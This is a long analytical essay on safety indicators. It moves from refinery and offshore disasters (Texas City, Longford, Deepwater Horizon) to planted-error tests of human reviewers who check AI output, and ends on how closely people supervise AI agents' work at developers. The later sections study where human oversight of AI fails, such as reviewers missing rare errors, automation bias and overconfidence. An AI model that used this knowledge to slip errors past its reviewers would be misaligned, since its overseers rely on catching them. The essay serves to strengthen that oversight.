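API warns against reading much into year-to-year changes and prefers a five-year average. It says this average has fallen since 2012 by 33% for the Tier 1 rate and 34% for the Tier 2 rate, though both rates have recently levelled off.

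The Tier 1 figure somewhat overstates the improvement. In 2012 API had only two years of data to average, and one of them was 2011, which had the highest rate in the series. The first full five-year average, for 2011 to 2015, is 0.0882, and the latest is 0.0655, or 26% lower. All of that improvement had happened by 2020, when the average reached 0.0606. The small rise since then could be chance.

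According to *Health & Safety*, from the refiners' trade association AFPM, Tier 1 rates in refining and petrochemicals have halved in a decade. API's refinery data show a smaller fall, though the two could differ because AFPM's figures include petrochemical plants. API's single-year rate fell by only 40% between 2015 and 2025, and even that overstates the improvement because 2015 was a bad year.

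Part of the sharp drop in 2016 could be due to a change in definition, if companies had already adopted it. The second edition, published that April, raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire damage from $25,000 to $100,000, which moved smaller fires into Tier 2. This change can't easily explain the whole drop, because Tier 2 events fell as well. The higher cost thresholds in the fourth edition could create another break in the series, although adjusting for inflation makes the definition more consistent over the long run.

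Using hours as the denominator also affects the trend. Between 2018 and 2025, Tier 1 events per refinery fell by about 8%, but the Tier 1 rate per hour worked rose by about 2%. The published figures imply that total hours worked fell by 17%, about twice as fast as the number of refineries. Refineries therefore look slightly safer by one measure and slightly more dangerous by the other, but neither change is large enough to rule out chance.

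In its March 2025 review, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board listed the indicator standard among the industry's positive changes since Texas City. It described how API and CCPS developed the standard and what the tiers contained, but did not cite the event rates as evidence that refineries had become safer.

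## Do the indicators say anything about major accidents?

People who recommend process safety indicators often claim that injury rates do not measure process safety, that process safety indicators describe the state of a plant's safeguards, and that these indicators forecast accidents. The evidence for these three claims differs a great deal. Much of the evidence cited for the claim about injury rates comes from disasters at sites with good injury records, such as Texas City, the Longford gas plant and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig.

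### Longford and the Deepwater Horizon

In September 1998 a heat exchanger broke open at Esso's Longford plant in Victoria, Australia. The fire killed two workers, and much of the state lost its gas supply for about two weeks. The exchanger had become so cold that its steel turned brittle, and it cracked when operators let warm oil back in. Esso had an impeccable injury record, but the record didn't reflect this danger because cold equipment affects it only when someone is hurt.

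On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP was in charge of the well, and a contractor, Transocean, owned the rig. The weight of the drilling mud in the well helped hold back the oil and gas, and the crew was replacing the mud with lighter seawater. That evening oil and gas surged up the well and exploded. Eleven people died, 17 were hurt, and the spill was the worst offshore spill in US history.

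Four managers, two from each company, had flown in about seven hours earlier. They came to credit the crew for seven years without a lost-time injury and to look for hazards that had recently hurt people on other rigs, according to *February Is For Remembrance*, a NASA safety message to staff. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) also describes them as helping to celebrate the rig's excellent injury rate.

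In *Management Walk-Arounds*, Hopkins argues that the visitors meant well but thought of safety as a matter of slips, trips and falls. All four had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers, and during their visit there were several signs that oil and gas were entering the well. Hopkins thinks they would almost certainly have recognised these signs if they had paid attention to the well. He may be too confident, because the rig's own crew, whose job was to watch the well, misread the same signs, and a visitor might have accepted the crew's explanation.

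### What BP and Transocean measured

BP's managers in the Gulf received a regular report of safety figures. These are some of the entries for 2009, the last full year before the blowout:

| Measure | BP's figure |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 |
| Rate of injuries causing days off work | 0 for BP staff, 0.1 for contractors |
| Losses of containment | 26 for BP, 2 for contractors |
| Incidents with high potential for harm | 11, of which one concerned process safety |
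| Overdue actions from safety audits | 0 |
| Actions from incident investigations closed | 100% |
| Overdue inspections and tests | No figure |
| Studies of major accident risks completed | No figure |
| Actions from those studies closed | No figure |

The three empty rows are for the leading indicators that BP's board committee had begun to follow in 2006, after Texas City. BP had put the right kind of measure on the form, but nobody had filled it in. The form also had no row for kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well and can lead to a blowout. Several Transocean rigs working for BP had experienced kicks.

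The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also reviewed the performance contracts of BP employees connected to the well. The contracts covered injury rates and tasks such as completing training, but had no goals for improving process safety. The cost goals were more demanding. A former vice president of drilling described "incredible pressure" to reduce costs in 2008 and 2009, when BP also raised his production targets. He told investigators he had tried to shield rig supervisors from this pressure. His successor's contract also had several cost goals, and the drilling unit's budget for 2009 fell by about 10%.

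Transocean asked every worker on its rigs to fill in a card each day describing something safe or unsafe they had seen. Workers mostly wrote about things that were easy to see, such as a colleague without safety glasses. Some hesitated to write anything critical because they believed people had lost their jobs over the cards. Others made trivial observations to meet the daily quota. Crew members said safety meetings dealt with how many cards they had written, not what was on them.

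In September 2009, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers that the company's "leading" indicators were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents. He suggested asking each rig's manager how many tasks had gone ahead without a discussion of the risks. He expected them all to answer zero, and he would then ask how they knew.

His own bonus formula had the same fault. Safety determined 20% of senior managers' bonuses, and the safety part covered injuries, the harm that incidents could have done and heavy objects dropped from a height. Financial results determined 70%. Transocean's figures for 2010 then looked better than those for the year before:

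| | 2009, to October | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| **Recordable injury rate** | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| **Potential severity rate** | 45.31 | 35.4 |
| **Deaths** | 4 | At least 11 |

The potential severity rate was meant to measure how bad incidents could have been, yet it fell in the year of the blowout. Based on these numbers, the safety part of the bonus came to 115% of its target. A committee of directors reduced it to 67.4% because of the deaths, but Transocean still told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year in safety. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

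BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, interpreted the figures in much the same way when he told staff in July 2010 that injuries and deaths had been falling before the blowout, which he called "a terrible exception to that trend". But a falling injury rate had never been evidence that a blowout was becoming less likely, so he was wrong to call the accident an exception.

### Why the lesson had not reached drilling

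BP's response to Texas City extended beyond its refineries. In 2006 it announced a new management system for its operations worldwide, with much stricter rules for identifying and reducing the risk of major accidents. It piloted the system in 2007 and began the main rollout in 2008. By the end of 2009 it reported that its Gulf of Mexico operations had adopted the system, but a member of the drilling group told investigators that the group had only just started using it in 2010.

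The plans for the Macondo well were older than the new rules. BP had assessed their risks with a 2001 method designed to make drilling more efficient. The method defined risk as uncertain events that could affect "the delivery of well objectives", and it covered possible harm to cost and schedule as well as safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no sign that BP later applied the new rules to the well.

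The division of work between the two companies made this harder. BP expected Transocean to manage safety on the rig through Transocean's own system, with a document to reconcile it with BP's. BP had owned the Texas City plant and employed its operators, but on the Deepwater Horizon it would have had to persuade another company to measure different things.

Regulators had not pressed either company to do so. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the offshore regulator, like OSHA on land, had treated injury figures as the main evidence of a company's safety. In 2012 and 2013, regulators from countries around the North Sea found a similar problem there. Companies often compared rigs by drilling speed and seldom by how well they controlled their wells. Penalties for slow drilling were common, and the regulators worried about how these would affect a driller's decision whether to stop.

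The measures with empty rows in BP's report were already on the form, so a late rollout doesn't explain the gaps. BP's process safety measures also came largely from plants that hold oil and gas in pipes and tanks. Counting leaks and overdue inspections makes sense there, but a drilling manager with perfect figures for both would not know how quickly the crew could detect a kick. Using an indicator for a new kind of work requires a fresh analysis of what could go wrong, and BP's report showed little sign of one.

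BP said in 2012 that it had since made substantial changes. Transocean told reporters that it was pleased the investigators had recognised its commitment to personal safety and that it would review any recommendations on process safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

### Accidents chosen after the event

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists several more disasters at sites with good injury records. The chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, that exploded in 1989 had run for several million working hours without a lost-time injury. In 2010 a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award from the refiners' trade association. A few weeks later a heat exchanger there, nearly 40 years old, burst and killed seven people. A refinery in Corpus Christi, Texas, won the same award despite a large fire and a release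 of hydrofluoric acid the year before. The association had judged entrants only on injuries, illnesses and deaths, but it has since begun to also consider process safety events.

These cases show that a site with a low injury rate can still have a major accident. But they can't show whether such sites have major accidents more often, less often or about as often as other sites. Investigators chose the cases because something had exploded, and writers on safety then picked out the ones with good injury records. If 80% of all refineries had good injury records, and those records were unrelated to explosions, about 80% of explosions would still happen at refineries with good records. Testing for a relationship requires including the sites where nothing exploded.

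### Injury rates and chemical accidents at 1,086 sites

Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008), in *Linking OII and RMP data*, examined whether injury rates were related to major accidents at American sites that stored large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Some managers believed that companies good at preventing injuries would also be good at preventing major accidents, because both depended on careful management. Other people, including Hopkins, argued that companies attend to what they measure and that a focus on injuries could make them complacent about larger hazards. The researchers noted that neither side seemed to have any data.

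They combined two sets of government records for 1996 to 2000. Sites with more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable chemicals had to report their accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency, and OSHA collected injury and illness figures from many workplaces. By comparing names and addresses, Elliott and colleagues found 1,086 sites in both. These included chemical plants, refineries, cold stores and poultry processors, with an average of about 400 workers each. The table compares the injury rates of sites that had accidents with those of sites that did not:

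| Type of accident | Sites that had one | Their injury rate | Injury rate at other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injury, on or off the site | 95 | 3.36 | 3.42 |
| A death, an evacuation, people sheltering indoors, environmental damage or at least $100,000 of property damage | 53 | 2.62 | 3.46 |

Sites with serious accidents had lower injury rates, which might suggest that preventing injuries makes accidents more likely. The researchers had a better explanation. Poultry processors have many injuries but few dangerous chemicals, whereas petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and far more that could explode. They therefore gave each site a hazard score:

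hazard score = sum, over all listed chemicals, of log₂(largest quantity held ÷ reporting threshold)

A site with one chemical at eight times the threshold has a hazard score of 3, and each doubling of the amount adds one point. Injury rates tended to be lower at sites with higher hazard scores, with a correlation of −0.44.

Once the researchers compared sites with similar scores, they found no statistically significant relationship between injury rates and either type of accident. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one they found about 14% of the time for accidents with injuries and 9% of the time for the others. Sites with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year seemed more likely to have an accident that hurt someone, but this could also have been chance. The results were similar when the researchers looked separately at 335 food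 processors and 228 chemical manufacturers.

The study found no support for the idea that a low injury rate means a low risk of major accidents. It found marginal support for a weaker idea, that a very high injury rate is a bad sign.

This study is much better evidence than a list of disasters, but it doesn't prove that no relationship exists. The accident groups had only 95 and 53 sites, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. For accidents with injuries, the unadjusted figures vary enough that the true difference could be more than one injury per 100 workers in either direction, about a third of the average rate. OSHA surveyed some sites as rarely as once in four years, so a site's figure could depend on one unusual year.

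Most of the accidents were also far smaller than Texas City. Only three of the 1,086 sites had one that killed anybody, and an accident could count just because neighbours had to stay indoors. The researchers compared injury rates and accidents from the same period, so they did not test whether injury rates in one year predicted accidents in the next. Workers hurt in a chemical accident could appear in both sets of records, which would tend to create a positive relationship, but the researchers still did not find a clear one.

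### How much of an injury record is luck

Even as a measure of personal safety, an injury rate is limited, because much of its year-to-year change at any one site is due to chance.

A site with 1,000 full-time workers and an underlying rate of 0.85, the same as Transocean's in 2009, should average 8.5 recordable injuries a year. If these happen independently, the actual number will be between 3 and 14 in about 96% of years, so the reported rate can vary from 0.3 to 1.4 without any change in safety. A manager whose bonus depends on that rate could earn the bonus one year and lose it the next by chance.

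Transocean's target for 2009 was a rate below 0.82, but two decimal places make the rate look far more precise than it is. Distinguishing an underlying rate of 0.85 from one of 0.82, by the usual standard of two standard deviations, would take about 750 million hours of work. That is more than the roughly 555 million hours BP's entire workforce worked in 2005.

The Deepwater Horizon's seven years without a lost-time injury are more impressive, though how impressive depends on the injury rate used for comparison. Suppose the crew worked 500,000 hours a year, or roughly 115 people working twelve-hour shifts every day. BP's contractors in the Gulf reported 0.1 lost-time injuries per 200,000 hours in 2009. At that rate, a rig would average 1.75 lost-time injuries in seven years, and about one rig in six (17%) would have none by luck.

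Transocean's own figure, for injuries that kept someone from their next shift, was 0.39. If the company calculated it on the same basis, we would expect nearly seven such injuries on the rig, and the chance of having none would be about one in 900, so luck would be a poor explanation. The crew may really have been careful about personal hazards, or people may have avoided reporting injuries for the same reason that some avoided writing critical cards.

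More data would remove most of the effect of chance, but even a perfectly measured injury rate would mainly reflect falls, trips and dropped objects. This is the main reason to think that injury rates don't measure process safety, and the results from the study of 1,086 sites are consistent with that conclusion. It is still unclear whether an exceptionally bad injury rate also suggests poor control of major hazards.

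### Describing the state of the safeguards

The case for process safety indicators is more direct. If staff test 100 alarms and ten don't sound, ten were broken, and establishing this doesn't require a theory of accidents or a study of disasters. But staff can test the wrong alarms, test them badly or record the results incorrectly.

Drilling has a comparable measure, which is how long a crew takes to notice that more fluid is flowing out of a well than they are pumping in. The two amounts are normally equal, and an excess may mean that oil or gas is pushing its way up. A crew that notices quickly can close the well, so the time taken shows how well this safeguard is working. In *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout*, Hopkins (2011) argues that neither company was serious about making this early warning system work.

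There was recent evidence that kick detection wasn't working. On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, a kick on the Deepwater Horizon went unnoticed for 33 minutes. Safety+Health's *Missing the 'bigger picture'* reports that BP investigated and discussed the matter with Transocean, but the companies did not make the changes. Transocean had also had trouble with late detection on rigs in other countries. A single rig may have too few kicks to calculate a rate of slow detection. But Transocean compiled statistics on such events across its fleet every year, so it could have tracked detection times across the company and investigated each slow one.

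In this case the indicator would have measured the safeguard that failed in the disaster. On 20 April the crew again recognised too late that the well was flowing. BP's count of losses of containment would have helped little, because it mainly covered leaks from other equipment.

Activity measures describe safeguards much less well. BP's Gulf report showed no overdue audit actions and 100% of investigation actions closed, yet the company had not applied its own stricter risk rules to Macondo. Transocean required crews to write a plan for each task, listing its hazards. Several of the rig's plans were vague and left out the hazards specific to this well. When Transocean audited the rig in 2009, its only recorded comment on the plans for critical tasks was that they should mention the company's management system more often. Counting finished plans would have given a good result, and the audit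 did little more than count them.

Asking people about safety can reveal problems that the counts don't show. In March 2010, consultants from Lloyd's Register reviewed the rig's safety culture and heard that the daily cards had produced unnecessary observations and that workers feared punishment. Transocean's count of cards would have shown only that the crew was taking part. For this reason, speakers at a 2012 hearing in Houston advised companies to check their indicators against surveys and accident investigations. They also advised companies to choose measures that workers think are important for preventing major accidents.

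There is good evidence that process safety indicators based on honest tests or failures in use describe the safeguards they cover, but not other safeguards. Whether activity measures describe safeguards depends on how well people did the work, which someone has to check separately.

### Forecasting accidents

Other things being equal, a plant with more broken safeguards should have more accidents, but researchers have produced little evidence of how strong the relationship is or which indicators show it best. Swuste and colleagues reviewed the field in 2019 and found plenty of writing about process safety indicators but little published empirical research. They judged most published indicators not "solid" enough. Nobody had yet demonstrated a connection between leading and lagging indicators, which one would expect if they belonged to the same chain of events.

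They also pointed out that most theories of major accidents explain past disasters and offer few starting points for choosing indicators. Safety culture is a popular candidate because companies can measure it with a questionnaire, but they found no conclusive evidence relating it to how safe a company is. The evidence is better for ordinary injuries. Elliott and colleagues describe a study of a company with more than 50 sites, in which two researchers found that survey scores at 12 of the sites correlated strongly with injury rates averaged over three years. Injuries are frequent enough to compare with survey scores, but the correlation doesn't show that the same questionnaire would identify the site most likely to have a major accident.

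Mazri similarly criticizes the American four-tier standard. Its triangle, like Heinrich's, is based on the assumption that fewer events near the base will mean fewer at the top. He writes that such a relationship "has never been proven valid" for process safety, and he doubts that the numbers could be simply proportional. The consequences of a leak depend on the wind, nearby engines and where people are standing, so a small change in circumstances can turn a minor event into a catastrophe.

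Part of this could be tested if American refineries all counted Tier 3 events, the challenges to safeguards, in the same way. A researcher could divide the refineries into halves by their Tier 3 counts and compare their Tier 1 events in the following year. If the half with more Tier 3 events had twice the risk of a Tier 1 event, the researcher would need about 70 Tier 1 events across both halves to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The refineries that report to API had 77 in 2025. One year of national data might therefore be enough, although differences in refinery size and clusters of events at the same site could mean that a few years are needed. The obstacle is that companies define Tier 3 events differently and keep the figures private.

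The same test isn't feasible for disasters. If one on the scale of Texas City happened every five years somewhere in the country, collecting 70 of them would take about 350 years. Anyone who says that an indicator predicts disasters must therefore argue in two steps, from failed safeguards to serious leaks and from serious leaks to explosions. Data can support the first step, but the second depends mainly on engineering judgement.

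*Thinking about process safety indicators*, by Hopkins, cites research showing that warning signs preceded virtually every major accident. This doesn't show how often accidents follow warnings, because nobody investigates the plants that had the same warnings and no explosion. In 2005 BP's Toledo refinery had about as many leaks per worker as Texas City had the year before its explosion, but Toledo had no comparable disaster.

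Even an excellent indicator would usually seem to be wrong. Suppose that 92 American refineries have one disaster every five years between them, and that an indicator flags the tenth of them with five times the disaster risk of the rest. A flagged refinery would have a disaster about once in 130 years. If the indicator gave each of these refineries a warning every year, more than 99% of the warnings would be followed by a year without a disaster there, and nearly two thirds of disasters would still happen at refineries it hadn't flagged.

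Safety indicators are a poor basis for predicting which plant will explode next, but a manager can repair a broken alarm without that prediction. At Texas City, nobody could have predicted from an indicator which night the tower's high-level alarm would fail to sound. A test the day before could still have shown that the alarm was unreliable.

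## Testing human reviewers with planted errors

A refinery tests an alarm by triggering it and checking whether it sounds. An organisation can run a similar test on the people who check AI work, called a planted-error test, by putting a known error among the items they review and recording whether they catch it. The share of planted errors that reviewers miss is a test-failure measure in Hopkins's sense. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for ensuring that human review of AI decisions is meaningful.

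People are harder to test than alarms because they may read more carefully if they know a test is under way, and they may learn to recognise the planted errors. Airports have long experience of both problems, because many test their baggage screeners this way on every shift.

### False guns in real bags

Airports use a system called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The US Federal Aviation Administration announced it for American checkpoints in 2000. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent and record their responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

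A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the system planted it. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false image. If it didn't, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. Airports usually plant threats in 1–4% of bags and score each screener by the share they detect. The European Union requires extra training for anyone who scores below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

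The best evidence on whether screeners' scores on planted threats reflect their ability to detect real ones comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

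Screeners who detected more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. Screeners caught 79% of the real items in those tests on average, and the results imply that a screener one standard deviation above average on planted threats would catch about 85%. Scores on planted threats therefore help tell better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would catch, because screeners detected a higher share of the planted threats than of the real items.

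Some planted threats are easier to spot because they look artificial, such as a bomb projected at an odd angle when the laptop, watch and belt all lie in line with the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine 600 images and found that about one planted threat in six had this flaw. They estimated that removing the flaw would raise the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

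Familiarity with the planted items may matter more. The average score in the four-year study rose over time, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognize the pictures. The typical screener saw about 345 planted threats every six months, from two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each. Each library showed only about 250 different objects, each from four angles. A company that reused a few dozen planted coding errors would probably have the same problem much sooner.

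It also takes many tests to score one person reliably. About 100 planted threats gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Researchers recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took 214 planted threats on average.

An airport screener sees enough bags to be scored individually, but most people who check AI work see far fewer items. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags, so 100 tests required about 3,450 bags. Someone who checked 20 pieces of AI work a day would need more than 170 working days to complete 100 tests at the same rate. Scoring a whole team is more practical. If a team catches 80 of 100 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%.

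### Rare errors are easier to miss

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can change how well people look for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a target and varied how many pictures contained one. The volunteers missed a much larger share of targets when targets were rare.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar effect among specialists. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers, and 50 without, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where half showed cancer. The table gives the share of targets that people missed in each experiment:

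| Share of images with a target | Missed by volunteers | Missed by radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 12% |
| 10% | 16% | Not tested |
| 1% | 30% | 30% |

Each of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed during ordinary work was found by at least one of the six in the later session, and seven were found by all six. The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms during ordinary work (20%, compared with 27%), though this difference could be chance. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes the usual explanation, that people demand stronger evidence and stop searching sooner when targets are rare.

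The same radiologists did much better in the second session than in their daily work. Cancers were far more common in that session, and the radiologists knew they were in an experiment. Either difference could have improved their performance, and either should worry anyone planning a planted-error test.

Suppose ten serious errors a year reach a company's reviewers. A manager tests the reviewers with a batch in which half the items are faulty, measures a catch rate of 88%, and expects about one error a year to get through. If the reviewers catch only 70% of errors in ordinary work, three will get through.

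The test overstates reviewers' performance less if the planted errors are rare and appear during normal work. Evans and colleagues added their cases so slowly that no radiologist reported recognising one, and they suggested using the method for routine quality audits. Airports plant threats far more often than real bombs appear, but they do so all the time, so the scores measure how screeners perform in their usual working conditions. If an airport planted threats for only one week a year, the scores would be poor evidence of how screeners perform during the rest of the year.

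The effect of rarity may be easy to reduce. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many misses in the laboratory were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. Haste is a less convincing explanation for the hospital results, because the radiologists believed they were reporting on real patients.

Other attempts to reduce the effect have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. Adding frequent targets of one kind did not help people find rare targets of another.

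*The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, found a similar pattern in millions of searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for 78 illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers of AI work behave similarly, planting many simple arithmetic mistakes could keep them alert to arithmetic without helping them notice an invented source.

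All these experiments involved looking for something in a picture. Checking a contract or a computer program also takes reasoning, so the effect of rarity may be larger or smaller there. If the effect carries over, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as AI systems become more accurate. The total number that get through could still fall, because there would be fewer errors.

### Doctors given faulty AI advice

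Researchers have also planted errors in the output of AI systems. In 2025 a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six invented cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations that half the doctors saw for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

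Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment, averaged over all six cases. If the errors did not lower scores in the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given faulty advice did worse than they would have on their own.

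Checking a finished draft is closer to what many reviewers of AI work do. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 American primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors edited them out before "sending" the replies. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately.

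Experienced reviewers catch more planted errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

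In these three experiments, between 22% and 50% of the test items or suggestions contained errors. Reviewers of a good AI system would see serious errors much less often, so their catch rate in ordinary work could be even lower. On the other hand, the doctors were not treating real patients and may have taken less care than usual.

### Programmers checking AI code

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions written by AI. An assertion is a statement in a program about what should be true at a certain point, such as that a list is in alphabetical order. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in their judgments of both, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed that they were less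 accurate on the incorrect ones.

Both percentages matter, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI as a signal detection task, in which people must tell signs of trouble from harmless variation. A test of this ability needs sound items as well as faulty ones.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 assertions are wrong and that programmers judge them all with the accuracy that Kaufman and Murali measured. They would reject about 25 of the 50 wrong assertions and 247 of the 950 correct ones, or about ten correct assertions for every error caught. A manager who saw only the catch rate might tell them to be stricter, and they could comply by rejecting even more correct assertions.

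OpenAI had used planted errors in code two years earlier. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the programs, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. AI models caught many more of the bugs than these reviewers did. The researchers thought this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, but also because some reviewers didn't know the software libraries involved and some bugs were very hard to find.

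### Choosing which errors to plant

A catch rate depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives an extreme example, though its reviewers were AI models and it used only a few short programs. The models caught all the textbook bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early. When spotting the bugs required knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the program. In one case the reviewer raised a different concern in all five attempts and declared the faulty program correct.

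McAleese and colleagues found that real bugs were usually easier for people to spot than bugs their contractors had inserted, because a person had already caught each of the real ones. A tester who reuses only past catches, to avoid inventing errors, would leave out whatever reviewers habitually miss. OpenAI's models also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless". Missed errors like these would make a harder test, and one more relevant to what reviewers overlook.

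A planted-error score can also help to estimate how many real errors get through:

estimated real errors = real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%. If they also catch 20 real errors, dividing 20 by 0.8 gives an estimate of 25 real errors, of which five escaped. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If reviewers catch only half of the real errors, there were 40 and 20 escaped, even though the catch rate for planted errors is still 80%.

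Reviewers may miss planted errors because they are hurried or because they don't know enough to recognise a mistake, and a low score doesn't distinguish between the two. A tester can tell which by showing them the work containing each missed error again and asking whether it is correct. Reviewers who see the problem at once may need more time or fewer items, while those who still approve the work need training or help from a specialist.

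Testers can plant some errors they would struggle to find themselves, because altering a correct answer is easier than noticing that an answer is wrong. But they can't plant a mistake they don't regard as one. Operators at Texas City routinely overfilled the tower, so a supervisor choosing errors for a test there would have had no reason to include overfilling.

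## What AI developers' disclosures of 2026 measured

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, use their own models for much of their programming and research. In 2026 both companies published figures about this work and some of what went wrong. Interpreting each figure requires knowing what it counts, out of what total, and who did the counting. Hopkins's three kinds of measure apply to the checking of AI work, but the companies' best-known figures measure output, like a refinery's count of barrels of petrol.

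### How much work the AI did

In a securities filing in October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The figure is a share of code, but it is easy to misread as a share of engineers. After Anthropic reported more than 80% for May, a post circulated online claiming that 80% of its engineers had "moved to agents" (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves), according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026). Neither percentage measures how carefully anyone read the code or how much of it worked.

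Anthropic also estimated that the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time. Claude supplies some of the ratings, so the estimate depends partly on how well Claude's judgement agrees with people's. The percentage doesn't show how good the human supervision was.

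OpenAI measured how often its agents finished research tasks without help. The company published these estimates in November, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026):

| Time the task would take a person | Finished in March | Finished in October |
|---|---|---|
| **2–4 hours** | 23% | 46% |
| **4–8 hours** | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents during those months, which could explain some of the rise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, increasing monitoring's share from 10% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%, with no change in the agents' abilities.

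The result also depends on who judges success and which tasks are counted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, includes an earlier set of figures for which an AI classifier judged the outcomes and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 50%, but if they all failed, the true rate is 40%. Uncertain tasks are probably also the ones that people find hardest to check.

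The October figures also mean that more than half of the agents' two-to-four-hour tasks failed or needed help. Failures are common enough for researchers to expect them, unlike the rare targets that people tend to miss in experiments. But the figures don't measure how many failures the researchers noticed themselves.

### How closely people checked it

In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours (5.7 eight-hour workdays) per researcher per day, 11 times as long as before. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. That is a rough upper limit on how closely one person could follow it all, though much of the work may not need close reading, since an agent can spend hours watching an experiment run.

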